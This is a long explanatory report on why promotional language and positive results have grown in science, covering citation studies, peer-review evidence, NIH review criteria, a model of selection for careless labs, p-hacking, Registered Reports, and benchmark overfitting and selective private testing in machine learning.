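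Clinical papers with a positive word received 9.4% more citations than others in the same journal, year and field. The difference was 13.0% in high-impact journals and indistinguishable from zero in the rest. Stavrova and colleagues found a similar association in 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, where one more percentage point of promotional words, about two words in an abstract, was associated with 9–14% more citations a year. If anything, the citation gap between men and women was wider when abstracts were more promotional, so these results give little reason to think that women would catch up by promoting their work more.

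Citations come from readers, not reviewers, and a novel paper may deserve both the word "novel" and its citations. Still, a preference model trained on citations could learn to reward promotional wording.

### What reviewers wrote about accepted papers

Peer reviews are usually confidential, but *Nature Communications* began letting authors publish theirs in 2016. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, used these reviews to study 15,328 of the journal's papers from 2016 to 2021. They had a large language model pick out the sentences in each introduction that advertise the paper's contribution. From these they calculated how much of the introduction was advertising and how many of its words were promotional. They then extracted 38,561 sentences in which reviewers commented on novelty. They scored each sentence 2 if it contained a positive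 word such as "highly", −1 if it contained a negative one such as "lack", and 1 otherwise.

Yang and Zhang split the papers into thirds by reference-based novelty. In the most novel third, papers with more promotional language got higher novelty scores from their reviewers. In the other two thirds, promotion made no detectable difference. They suggest that reviewers can easily see when a paper isn't new, whereas a very unusual paper benefits from some explanation of why it matters. This fits Uzzi's view well. Among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more about those with more promotion. Yang and Zhang's explanation is that the evidence of novelty in these papers is ambiguous enough for wording to sway some reviewers.

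These results are weak, though. Even in the most novel third, the whole model explains only about 1.3% of the variation in scores. The paper claims that promotion works only in that third because the result there is statistically significant and the others aren't, but it doesn't test whether the results differ from each other. The coefficient for promotional words is 0.027 in the top third, 0.013 in the bottom third and zero in the middle. Since the estimates for less novel papers are zero or slightly positive, they don't support the paper's conclusion that excessive promotion "backfires" for those papers and lowers their ratings.

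The scoring is also a problem, because a neutral remark about novelty earns a point and silence earns nothing. A reviewer who discusses novelty at length can therefore produce a higher score than one who briefly approves, so promotional language might lead reviewers to discuss novelty without convincing them of it. The measure of disagreement has the same flaw, since it counts one reviewer who mentions novelty and another who doesn't as disagreeing. Promotion and novelty are also barely correlated in these papers (0.05 and 0.02), so either one explains less than 0.3% of the variation in the other.

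The most serious limitation is that every paper in the sample had been accepted, so the sample can't show whether promotion helps or hurts a paper's chances. Suppose that heavy promotion of an unoriginal result usually annoys reviewers, and the journal rejects most of these papers. The few it accepts are those whose reviewers didn't mind, so a researcher who looks only at accepted papers will find that hype does no harm to unoriginal ones. If hype instead helps some unoriginal papers get accepted, the sample includes those papers but not similar ones with plainer introductions that were rejected, and nobody can compare the two. The sample also contains very few harsh reviews. Among papers that advertised new results, only 0.8% had a reviewer who said that the results weren't new.

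Yang and Zhang also analysed the published introductions, which authors may have rewritten after reading the reviews. If a reviewer asks authors to explain more clearly why their method is new, and they do, the review makes the final text more promotional. In a check of 50 papers against earlier preprints, the titles, abstracts and reference lists were largely unchanged in more than 80% of cases. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check did not cover the introductions.

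### A randomised trial of spin

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), a randomised trial by Boutron and colleagues, gives firmer causal evidence, but about spin rather than adjectives. They chose published abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no statistically significant effect on the primary outcome but the conclusion made it sound useful. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. The participants were experienced readers of this literature, including researchers who had published clinical trials and reviewers for French national grants.

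Readers of the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. They were also more interested in reading the full article, by 0.77 points, which could matter when an editor is deciding whether to send a paper out for review. But they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous and no more important. Perhaps some noticed that the conclusion didn't match the numbers and marked the study down for it, but still came away with a better impression of the drug.

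The trial shows that slanted reporting can shift expert judgment, even among people who review research. It is weaker evidence about promotional adjectives, which often don't misreport anything. In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell note that there is still no good evidence that hype causes funding success, and that an earlier pilot study with clinicians was too small to settle whether hype biases them. Their own randomised trial compares hyped and plain versions of abstracts from spinal care journals, but its readers are students, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about grant panels.

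### Do reviewers take spin out?

Reviewers remove a good deal of spin, but they miss much of it and occasionally ask for more. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) examined 128 published, peer-reviewed reports on medical treatments and found spin in 84% of the abstracts.

In a follow-up published in 2016, the group compared the submitted manuscripts and published versions of 128 reports in BioMed Central's medical journals, where the reviews are available. Reviewers spotted at least one example of spin in 55% of the manuscripts. They flagged 123 examples, and authors deleted 82 completely. But in 76% of the reports, reviewers missed spin in the conclusion of the abstract. For 19 reports (15%), reviewers asked the authors to add spin, and in 11 cases the authors did.

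Reviewers mostly push against spin in the text they comment on, which is some evidence that they don't simply reward it. But a minority of their requests are for more spin, so some reviewers do cause the problem. An author who has received such a request may well write the next paper with it in mind.

Reviewers catch far more spin when spotting it is part of their job. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of medical research, has to publish a full report of every project it pays for. Its reviewers and editors check that the conclusions match the results, and they can demand changes but can't reject a report. In *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues (2021) found that reviewers and editors identified spin in 55 of 64 reports (86%). The spin included hype, and one reviewer objected to authors calling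 an outcome "robust". Authors changed the text in 38 of the 55 reports and gave a satisfactory reason not to in nine others.

The rate is higher than at the BioMed Central journals, but the two are only loosely comparable. PCORI reports are much longer than journal articles, which gives reviewers more text to object to, and their authors don't need to impress anyone to get them published.

The same projects also produced journal articles, where the corrections mostly didn't carry over. Of the 44 articles to which PCORI's criticisms could apply, 27 (61%) contained the same spin. Many of these had been accepted before the authors heard from PCORI, but among articles accepted afterwards the share was still 58%. Some authors apparently toned down a claim in the report for their funder but still made it in the journal article.

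## Are reviewers and funders the cause of the change?

Reviewers and funders are partly the cause, but what authors expect reviewers to want probably matters more than what reviewers do. At one economics journal, authors had already shaped their results before reviewers saw them, and peer review changed little. But when psychology journals agreed to publish studies whatever the outcome, the share of positive results was less than half the usual figure, which suggests that evaluators' rules matter a great deal. The evidence on promotional wording is weaker.

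### Four explanations

Authors may be responding to reviewers and funders or copying one another, or competition may be favouring those who already write boldly. English as a whole may also be changing, and scientific English with it.

More than one of these is probably at work, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Authors answer evaluators | Wording shifts soon after a funder changes its criteria, towards the words in the new criteria, and not at other funders |
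| Competition selects bold writers | Winning texts are more promotional than losing ones, and the average moves as people enter and leave science, while individuals change little |
| Authors copy one another | New words spread from laboratory to laboratory, and survive after a funder drops the criterion that prompted them |
| Language drifts | The same words rise just as fast in texts that nobody scores, such as lecture notes |

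General drift in language seems too weak to explain the change alone, since positive words rose far less in books than in biomedical papers. Testing whether scientists copy the style from one another would require following individual scientists and their students over decades, which the large word-count studies don't do. Most of the evidence concerns evaluators and competition.

### What NIH asked for

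When Millar's team reported the rise of hype in NIH grants, some commentators asked whether NIH was partly to blame. NIH invites applications through funding opportunity announcements, which describe the research it wants and how reviewers will judge it. In a second paper, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) searched 16,495 of these announcements, about 160 million words in total, for the 139 words in the lexicon. All but one appeared, and their combined frequency rose 41%, from 7,737 per million words in 1992 to 10,914 in 2020.

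About half of that increase comes from two words that probably aren't hype. "Key" gained 1,003 uses per million and "senior" gained 555, presumably because NIH calls the leading researchers on a project "senior/key personnel". The published percentages imply that the other words together rose by only about 22%. Over a slightly longer period, the rate in successful applications more than doubled, and by 2020 it was higher than in NIH's own announcements, so if applicants were copying NIH's language, they also went further than NIH did.

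The team then checked whether the use of each word changed in parallel in announcements and applications. For 55 of the 138 words the correlation was stronger than 0.5, though three of these ("major", "compelling" and "imperative") moved in opposite directions. The closest matches included "impactful", "scalable" and "transformative". The paper concludes that the growth of hype in applications may partly be a response to instructions from NIH.

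That may be true, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. As with the correlations between grants and journal abstracts, two series that rise over the same period will correlate whatever the cause. Suppose a straight-line trend accounts for 80% of the year-to-year variation in each of two series and the rest is unrelated noise. Their correlation will be about 0.8, even if neither influences the other. The price of an American postage stamp also rose between 1992 and 2020, and would probably correlate well with the use of "novel". The usual significance tests don't help, because they treat each year as independent evidence, when each year's value depends heavily on the year before.

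Researchers usually get around this by correlating yearly changes instead of levels, which removes a steady trend, or by checking whether one series tends to move first. Millar and colleagues compared levels in the same year, so their analysis can't show whether NIH led or followed. NIH staff read thousands of applications and could easily pick up "transformative" from them. A better test would match each application to the announcement it answered and check whether applicants use a word more when that announcement uses it. The team acknowledges that it didn't make this comparison.

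It is a little surprising that so few words passed. Nearly all the words rose in applications, so any that also rose steadily in announcements should have shown a high correlation, and most didn't. Some are probably too rare to show a clear trend, but applicants seem to have picked up much of their promotional vocabulary from somewhere other than NIH's announcements.

Some funders do ask for hype directly in their announcements. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* quotes one from 2020 that told applicants to discuss how they would continue their "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research". The paper calls this announcement typical, which seems unlikely, since the scheme was called Revolutionizing Innovative, Visionary Environmental Health Research. Still, applicants to that scheme could hardly avoid using such words.

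### When NIH began to score innovation

NIH's review criteria are a better place to look for a cause, because they changed on known dates. According to NIH minutes, its director announced five explicit criteria (significance, approach, innovation, investigator and environment) in May 1997, after officials had debated whether to add one for creativity. Reviewers had to discuss each criterion separately in written critiques of applications submitted from October 1997, but they still gave a single overall score. NIH (1997) told reviewers to weight the criteria as they saw fit, and gave the example of important work that is not innovative but that a field needs to move forward.

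From May 2009, each assigned reviewer scored the five criteria separately, according to NIH's *Enhancing Peer Review Survey Results Report* (2011). In January 2010, NIH reorganised the application form to match the criteria, so even applicants with nothing unusual to offer had to write something about innovation. Significance and innovation remained separate until January 2025, when NIH merged them into one factor. *NIH Introduces Simplified Review Framework for Research Grants* (Seger, 2023) had explained the change in advance.

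If applicants respond to criteria, promotional wording should have risen faster after 1997 or after 2009. Millar's team didn't test this. They found that the share of grant abstracts with at least one promotional word rose in most years from 1985 to 2020. That doesn't suggest a sudden jump, but the total could easily mask a change in how fast a few words spread.

The kinds of words that rose fit the criteria fairly well. In the grant abstracts, words for novelty rose by 207% and words for importance by 50%, the largest absolute increases among the eight groups that Millar and colleagues distinguished. But the five criteria are so broad that most of the other groups fit too. "Rigorous" fits the criterion on approach, and "talented" the one on investigators. Words such as "incredible" and "exciting" fit none of the criteria, so they are better evidence that something else influenced the wording.

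Under NIH's 2004 criteria, reproduced in *Comparison Of Updated And Previous Criteria For Evaluating Research Grant Applications* (2004), reviewers judged whether a study addressed "an important problem". By 2018, they were judging whether it addressed "an important problem or a critical barrier to progress in the field" (NIH, 2018). Between 1985 and 2020, "critical" gained 555 uses per million words in grant abstracts, while "important" lost 147. In journal abstracts from NIH-funded research, which aren't judged by those criteria, each word gained about 400. We would expect this pattern if applicants were borrowing NIH's phrase. But "critical" may have been rising in applications long before NIH adopted it, and comparing only 1985 with 2020 can't show when the change happened.

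It isn't clear how much a good innovation score helped, either. In an NIH survey of the staff who run its panels and manage its grants, more disagreed than agreed that the criterion scores were consistent with the overall scores. Applicants might still respond to the heading on the form.

The best test would compare applications to NIH with applications to a funder that kept its criteria, such as a private foundation, in the years around 1997 and 2009. The 2025 merger allows another test. Innovation no longer has its own score, so if applicants are responding to the criteria, they should use words for novelty less often. But NIH's success rate fell sharply at about the same time, and fiercer competition could lead applicants to use those words more.

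NIH's criteria can't fully explain the increase in promotional language, because promotional words have risen in all 23 fields that Cunningham and colleagues studied, including business, where few researchers apply to NIH. Other funders and journals may have encouraged the same style, but that would attribute the increase to evaluators in general rather than to what NIH did on a particular date.

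### Selection without intent

Competition can change how a field works even if none of its members tries to please anyone. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed this with a computer model of 100 laboratories, none of which ever cheats. In the main version the laboratories differ only in effort, meaning how much care they take to avoid false results, on a scale from 1 to 100. All of them start at 75. Time passes in turns:

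1. Each laboratory may begin a study. Careful work is slow, so the chance of starting one in a given turn is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort). That is 62% at an effort of 75 and 100% at an effort of 1.
2. The laboratory tests a new hypothesis. One in ten is true. If the hypothesis is true, the study detects the effect 80% of the time. If it is false, the study wrongly finds an effect with probability 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × effort), which is 5% at an effort of 75 and 67% at an effort of 1.
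3. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones, and the laboratory earns credit for each paper.
4. One laboratory closes. The model draws ten at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten more, and the one with the most credit founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods. Occasionally the new laboratory's effort differs slightly from its parent's, in a random direction.

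The formulas show why careful laboratories lose. This table applies them to three levels of effort:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 turns | True findings per 100 turns | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 5 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 6 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 8 | 88% |

A laboratory that takes the least care publishes almost nine times as many papers as a careful one, so it is far more likely to have successors. Over a million turns, effort falls close to its minimum, and most published findings are false. The careless laboratories make slightly more true discoveries because they work faster, but they also publish so many false ones that a reader has little hope of finding the true ones.

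Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories in their model repeat published studies, and took away 100 papers' worth of credit from any laboratory whose finding failed to replicate. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still ended up near its minimum. Some careless laboratories escaped the penalty by luck, and the luckiest of them had the most credit of all.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in the version where laboratories could change how often they replicate. With the error fixed, laboratories at first do almost nothing but replications, because these are always publishable, but they do them with less and less care. They eventually abandon replication because careless new research brings greater rewards. The false-positive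 rate still reaches 67%. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, and the main conclusion stands.

The model shows that this process is possible, not that it has happened. Its laboratories succeed only by publishing, whereas real hiring committees also read candidates' papers and ask other people about them. Smaldino and McElreath think the result holds as long as negative results are harder to publish or careless work is faster. Both conditions seem realistic, but they didn't explore the full range of settings. Their real-world evidence is that studies in the social and behavioural sciences were too small. Across 44 reviews covering 1960 to 2011, the average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve despite repeated calls for larger samples. However, the model predicts a decline, and the chance of detection stayed about the same. Perhaps it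 was already as low as it would go by 1960, or perhaps something else in science keeps standards from falling.

Smaldino and McElreath's model doesn't include wording, but they cite the spread of "novel" and "groundbreaking" as another sign of pressure to stand out. Selection on adjectives must be much weaker than selection on effort. In the Danish grant data from Qiu and colleagues, the share of promotional words was 0.04 percentage points higher in funded proposals than in rejected ones. About one in six proposals was funded, so the share in funded proposals was only about 0.03 percentage points above the average for all proposals.

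A rough calculation shows how much of the rise in promotional language selection by funders could explain. Suppose that after each round of funding, every new proposal matches the average of the last winners, which raises the share of promotional words by 0.03 points a round. The share in NIH abstracts rose by about 0.7 points between 1985 and 2020. If a round is a five-year grant, there were seven rounds, and selection would account for roughly 0.2 points, or about a third of the rise. If applicants instead copy the latest winners every year, there were 35 rounds, and selection would account for about 1 point, more than the whole rise.

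These figures combine Danish proposals with American abstracts and assume that the advantage never changed, so they are only a rough guide to scale. But they suggest that scientists are replaced too slowly for selection alone to explain the trend. Scientists would also have to read successful proposals and imitate them, as many do.

### Results shaped before review

Authors can also shape their results for reviewers. They may leave out outcomes or analyses that didn't work (selective reporting), or go further and keep adjusting the analysis until it gives the result they want (p-hacking).

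The name comes from the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, and economists often treat results below 10% as weak evidence. Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment has a 64% chance of finding at least one below 5%. Researchers can also drop awkward observations or collect more data until the p-value falls below the threshold. Machine-learning researchers can do something similar by tuning a method until it scores well on a test set.

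P-hacking produces an excess of published results just past the threshold for statistical significance. Journals that preferred significant results would produce a similar excess, even if every author were honest. Separating the two requires the papers that journals rejected. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) uses 20,206 test results from papers submitted between 2013 and 2018 to the *Journal of Human Resources*, an economics journal that accepts about 6% of submissions. The sample includes papers rejected by the editor, papers rejected after review, and the first and final drafts of accepted papers.

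Results in the first submissions already clustered around the 5% and 10% thresholds, much as they do in published papers. The journal's reviewers can't have caused that. Brodeur and colleagues then looked only at results close to a threshold and asked how often they fell on the significant side:

- **Editors** leaned slightly against such results. In papers they rejected without review, near-threshold results were about 14 percentage points more likely to fall just inside the 10% line.
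- **Reviewers** leaned slightly towards them. Papers with strongly positive recommendations were about 8 points more likely than those with negative ones to have a result just inside the 5% line. That estimate is itself significant only at the 10% level, which is awkward in a paper on this subject.
- **Revision** made little difference to the main results of accepted papers.

Overall, accepted papers had about the same pattern of near-threshold results as rejected ones. The paper concludes that authors, not peer review, are mainly responsible for the clustering.

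The evidence that p-hacking caused the clustering is weaker than the comparison between editors and reviewers. If a paper reports an effect of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010, the ratio appears to be 2, just past the 5% threshold of 1.96, but the unrounded ratio could be anywhere between about 1.86 and 2.16. After the researchers corrected for rounding, almost none of their formal tests detected p-hacking in the first submissions. Some papers had already been reviewed at other journals, so their "first" submissions may include changes that earlier reviewers requested.

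A survey of 143 economists gives more direct evidence of what authors do. In the previous five years, 30% had abandoned a study after finding no effect, 46% had at least once reported only some of the outcomes they had examined, and 24% had changed a hypothesis to fit the results. These are probably underestimates, since people are often reluctant to admit to such practices, even anonymously. On average, the economists rated the importance of statistical significance to editors and reviewers at 8 out of 10, and those who rated it higher were more likely to have stopped or shelved a study that found no effect.

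Brodeur's team goes too far in saying that economists "falsely" believe that reviewers strongly prefer significant results. Reviewers did favor such results slightly, and nobody knows how they would have treated the studies that authors never submitted. Even if the claim is right, reviewers would still be part of the cause, because authors were responding to what they thought reviewers wanted. Stricter reviewing would do little about this, and even a change in reviewers' real preferences would have no effect until authors believed it had happened. The clustering in first submissions also fits Smaldino and McElreath's explanation, in which successful laboratories pass on habits that happen to produce significant results, without anyone thinking about reviewers.

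### Accepting papers before the results exist

A Registered Report removes the reward for positive results. Researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data, and reviewers judge the plan. A journal that accepts the plan commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. According to *Registered Reports*, science gives researchers few incentives to repeat earlier studies or report negative results, and the format's supporters hoped to correct this imbalance.

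Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology, all those published by November 2018 that they could include, with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

This comes closest to an intervention on evaluators' rules, but nobody assigned authors to the format at random. Authors may choose it for riskier ideas, since they know the journal will publish the paper even if the idea fails. They may also use it to replicate published findings they doubt. If so, the low figure would partly reflect the hypotheses tested, not only the change in rules.

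The objection could explain much of the 44%, but it can't explain the 96%. Even if every hypothesis in a field were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support only about 80% of them. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need to be right almost every time and run studies that almost never miss a real effect. Yet the average study in Smaldino and McElreath's reviews missed small effects three times out of four. Most effects in psychology may not be that small, but the studies would still need to be far better than researchers generally think they are.

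We can estimate this roughly by making assumptions that are generous to the ordinary papers. If 90% of their hypotheses were true, their studies detected real effects 80% of the time, and the false-positive rate were 5%, about 73% of honest reports would be positive. Safer hypotheses would then explain 29 points of the 52-point gap, leaving 23 for selective reporting, p-hacking and journals' preferences. The true remainder is probably larger, because 90% is very optimistic. When researchers have repeated published social science studies with large samples, only about half of the positive findings have held up.

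The comparison can't separate the effect of authors from that of reviewers, because the format changes both at once. Reviewers can no longer reject a paper for finding nothing, so authors have little reason to hide a null result. But the journal's rule causes both changes, which makes a fairly strong case that evaluators' incentives matter for results.

Registered Reports may do very little to reduce promotional language. Reviewers still have to decide whether the question is worth asking, and authors have no results to persuade them with, so authors may rely more on words like "crucial" and "novel". Counting those words in Registered Reports and in similar ordinary papers would be an easy way to check.

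## How have machine-learning researchers adapted to benchmarks?

Machine-learning researchers have become very good at raising benchmark scores, but part of the rise comes from habits that don't improve any method. Researchers tune their own method more carefully than competing ones or report the best of many attempts, and developers sometimes train models on data that includes the test. The damage varies a lot. Model rankings on two standard image-recognition benchmarks stayed almost intact after years of reuse, while OpenAI gave up on a leading coding benchmark 18 months after publishing it.

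### Why a best score helps a paper

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run their methods on the same questions and call the best published score the state of the art. This suits reviewers with many papers and little time, because checking whether a paper's method has the highest numbers in its results table takes less thought than judging whether its idea is interesting.

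Some early evidence comes from the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) describes a program that predicted ICLR's decisions from simple features of each paper, such as its number of equations. The program was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the feature for whether the abstract contained "state of the art", accuracy fell by 3.5 points, nearly half of that gain. The phrase therefore helped predict the decisions, but this doesn't show that it impressed anyone, and four other features, including whether the paper had an appendix, mattered more.

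Newer ICLR reviews suggest that reviewers care at least as much about how a new method is compared with older ones, called baselines, as about whether it beats them. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, had a language model label the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers listed for 4,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. Low-rated papers typically drew complaints about weak baselines. Complaints about novelty predicted ratings best, followed by complaints about experiments. Praise for a paper's results was among the eleven strongest predictors, but complaints about results, such as gains that were too small, were not. These are correlations, and a paper with weak baselines probably has other faults too.

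When a reviewer asks an author to compare a new method with three more, the request easily becomes pressure for the new method to beat them. The pressure seems to vary by subfield. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students. The three who worked on language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none.

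Conference organisers have told reviewers for years not to require state-of-the-art results. ACL-IJCNLP 2021's *Reviewing Advice* says that some earlier reviewers gave low scores to any system that missed the state of the art. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main language-processing conferences, tells reviewers that such results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide says that the lack of them is not by itself a reason to reject. Organisers rarely make rules against things nobody does, so these rules are decent evidence that some reviewers have required such results, though not of how many. Reviewers can still ask for comparisons. ACL Rolling Review's own example of a good, specific criticism is that the authors should have compared their method with recent methods X, Y and Z.

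*Position* (2024), which calls for machine learning to publish more negative results, argues that when reviewers reward only winning methods, researchers have little reason to try speculative ideas and those with the most computing power have an advantage. Automated reviewers may add to the pressure. According to *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), weak comparison with baselines was an especially common complaint in reviews written by language models, while human reviewers paid more attention to computing costs.

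### Neglected baselines

Most methods have settings, such as how fast a model learns, that researchers tune by trying many values and keeping the best. Suppose an old method and a new one both reach 80% when fully tuned, and 76% with settings picked in a hurry. An author who spends a month on the new method and an afternoon on the old one will report a four-point gain. The author may believe the gain is real, since researchers can neglect a rival's method simply because they don't enjoy tuning it.

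The best-known case comes from research in the late 2010s on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Neural networks had come to dominate the field, and many papers claimed substantial advances. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) tested recent neural systems against properly tuned simple methods, and the neural systems mostly failed to beat them. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods, such as looking for similar users or items, could outperform 11 of the 12 neural systems it managed to reproduce. None of the complex neural systems was consistently better than older learning techniques either.

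All 12 systems had appeared at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018, so reviewers had accepted the comparisons. That isn't surprising, because a results table doesn't show how much effort went into each row. Reviewers can even penalize thorough authors, so *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that they ask themselves whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. A paper that reports one simple idea that worked and two that failed should be rated above one that combines three ideas without checking which helped.

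Weak baselines are still common in at least one field. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks, such as citation links between papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had already scored in someone else's paper.

That figure sounds worse than it is. The papers report about 31 results each, and Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons. If each result had a one-in-forty chance of falling significantly short by luck alone, about 54% of papers would have at least one shortfall even if everyone ran every baseline equally well. Ritzert also compares each result with the best earlier one, which probably benefited from some luck, and some results may come from slightly different test conditions.

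Other figures in the paper are harder to explain away. On the Actor dataset, 29.6% of individual results were below a value already in the literature. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published value would have closed at least half of the gap between the baseline and the state of the art. Some datasets are also poor tests of what they are supposed to measure. In 57.3% of the papers that use the Cornell dataset, a plain neural network that ignores the links beats every more elaborate method.

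### The best of twenty

Researchers can also raise a score by trying many versions of a method and reporting the best, which is the machine-learning counterpart of p-hacking. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a team trains 20 versions of a model, and each would correctly answer 70% of all the questions that a benchmark could contain. The team tests them on 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score, which measures how far it typically strays from 70% by luck, is

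√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points.

Suppose a lab tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the standard error of each score is about 1.45 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best version will therefore score about 72.7%, which is 2.7 points above its true accuracy. A rival who tests an equally good model once will usually get a lower score.

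| Equal versions tried | Average score of the best | Gain from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 71.7% | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 72.7% | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 73.6% | 3.6 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, so even a small team can get much of it. Larger test sets reduce the gain to only about 0.9 points for the best of 20 attempts on 10,000 questions.

The assumption of independent errors is wrong for most benchmarks, however, because every version answers the same questions. If the 1,000 questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together. Only luck that differs between versions helps the team pick a flattering one. If two unrelated models are each right 70% of the time, exactly one of them would be right on 42% of the questions. Versions of the same model differ in this way far less often. If they do so on only a quarter as many questions (10.5%), the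 selection effect halves, to about 1.35 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) makes the general point.

Even a reduced effect matters when the reported gains are small. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined papers that use benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. In the 60 comparisons that could be converted to a 0-to-5 scale, the median improvement was 0.28 points, smaller than every noise floor the paper calculated for such benchmarks. Lowering the floor much would require far more test items.

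### Reusing the same test

Researchers usually check a model's benchmark score after each attempt and use it to decide what to try next, and other teams do the same with published scores. In theory, this can inflate scores much more than training 20 versions and picking the best. For example, a program could answer a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by guessing at random. It submits a full set of guesses and receives a score. If the score is above 50%, it keeps the guesses, and if it is below 50%, it reverses them all. After 1,000 rounds, it answers each question with the majority of its stored guesses. This final set of answers scores about 79% on the benchmark, although the program would get about 50% on new questions.

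Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the worst-case inflation for yes-or-no problems as proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of attempts and n the number of questions. They also prove that the worst-case inflation is much smaller when each question has many possible answers, as in recognising objects in photographs, and note that there was little concrete evidence of serious overfitting on popular benchmarks of that kind.

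The best-known test of whether researchers had overfit their models to benchmarks is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each extra point on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. The top scorers therefore lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their models to the quirks of the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

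Roelofs and colleagues (2019) came to a similar view from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions where entrants can repeatedly check their models against a public test set while the organisers hold back fresh data of the same kind. Across about a hundred competitions, they found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at individual tuning runs and found that in about 60% of them, the extra searching did not lead to settings that performed worse on new data.

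These results are fairly reassuring about reusing test sets. Similar models and large test sets probably explain part of them, and researchers, unlike the guessing program, also get ideas from outside the benchmark. But the results provide little evidence about neglected baselines. New test data wouldn't have exposed the problem with recommender systems, because a badly tuned baseline does badly on it too.

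### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks chat models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that work much like chess ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had been testing many private versions of their models there and publishing the score of only the one they chose. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

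This is the best-of-20 problem without the protection of shared questions, since different visitors judge each version on different prompts. To show the effect, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That's correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

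The main disagreement is over how much a developer gains on the Arena leaderboard by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues' simulations give a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but elsewhere in the paper about 100 points from testing 10. Both can't be right, because the gain must grow with the number of versions. LMArena objects that the simulation relies on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It estimates the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the boost disappears as new votes arrive. A rough check supports LMArena on how much of a boost comes from luck. If each version gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points on the Arena's scale, and the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high by chance.

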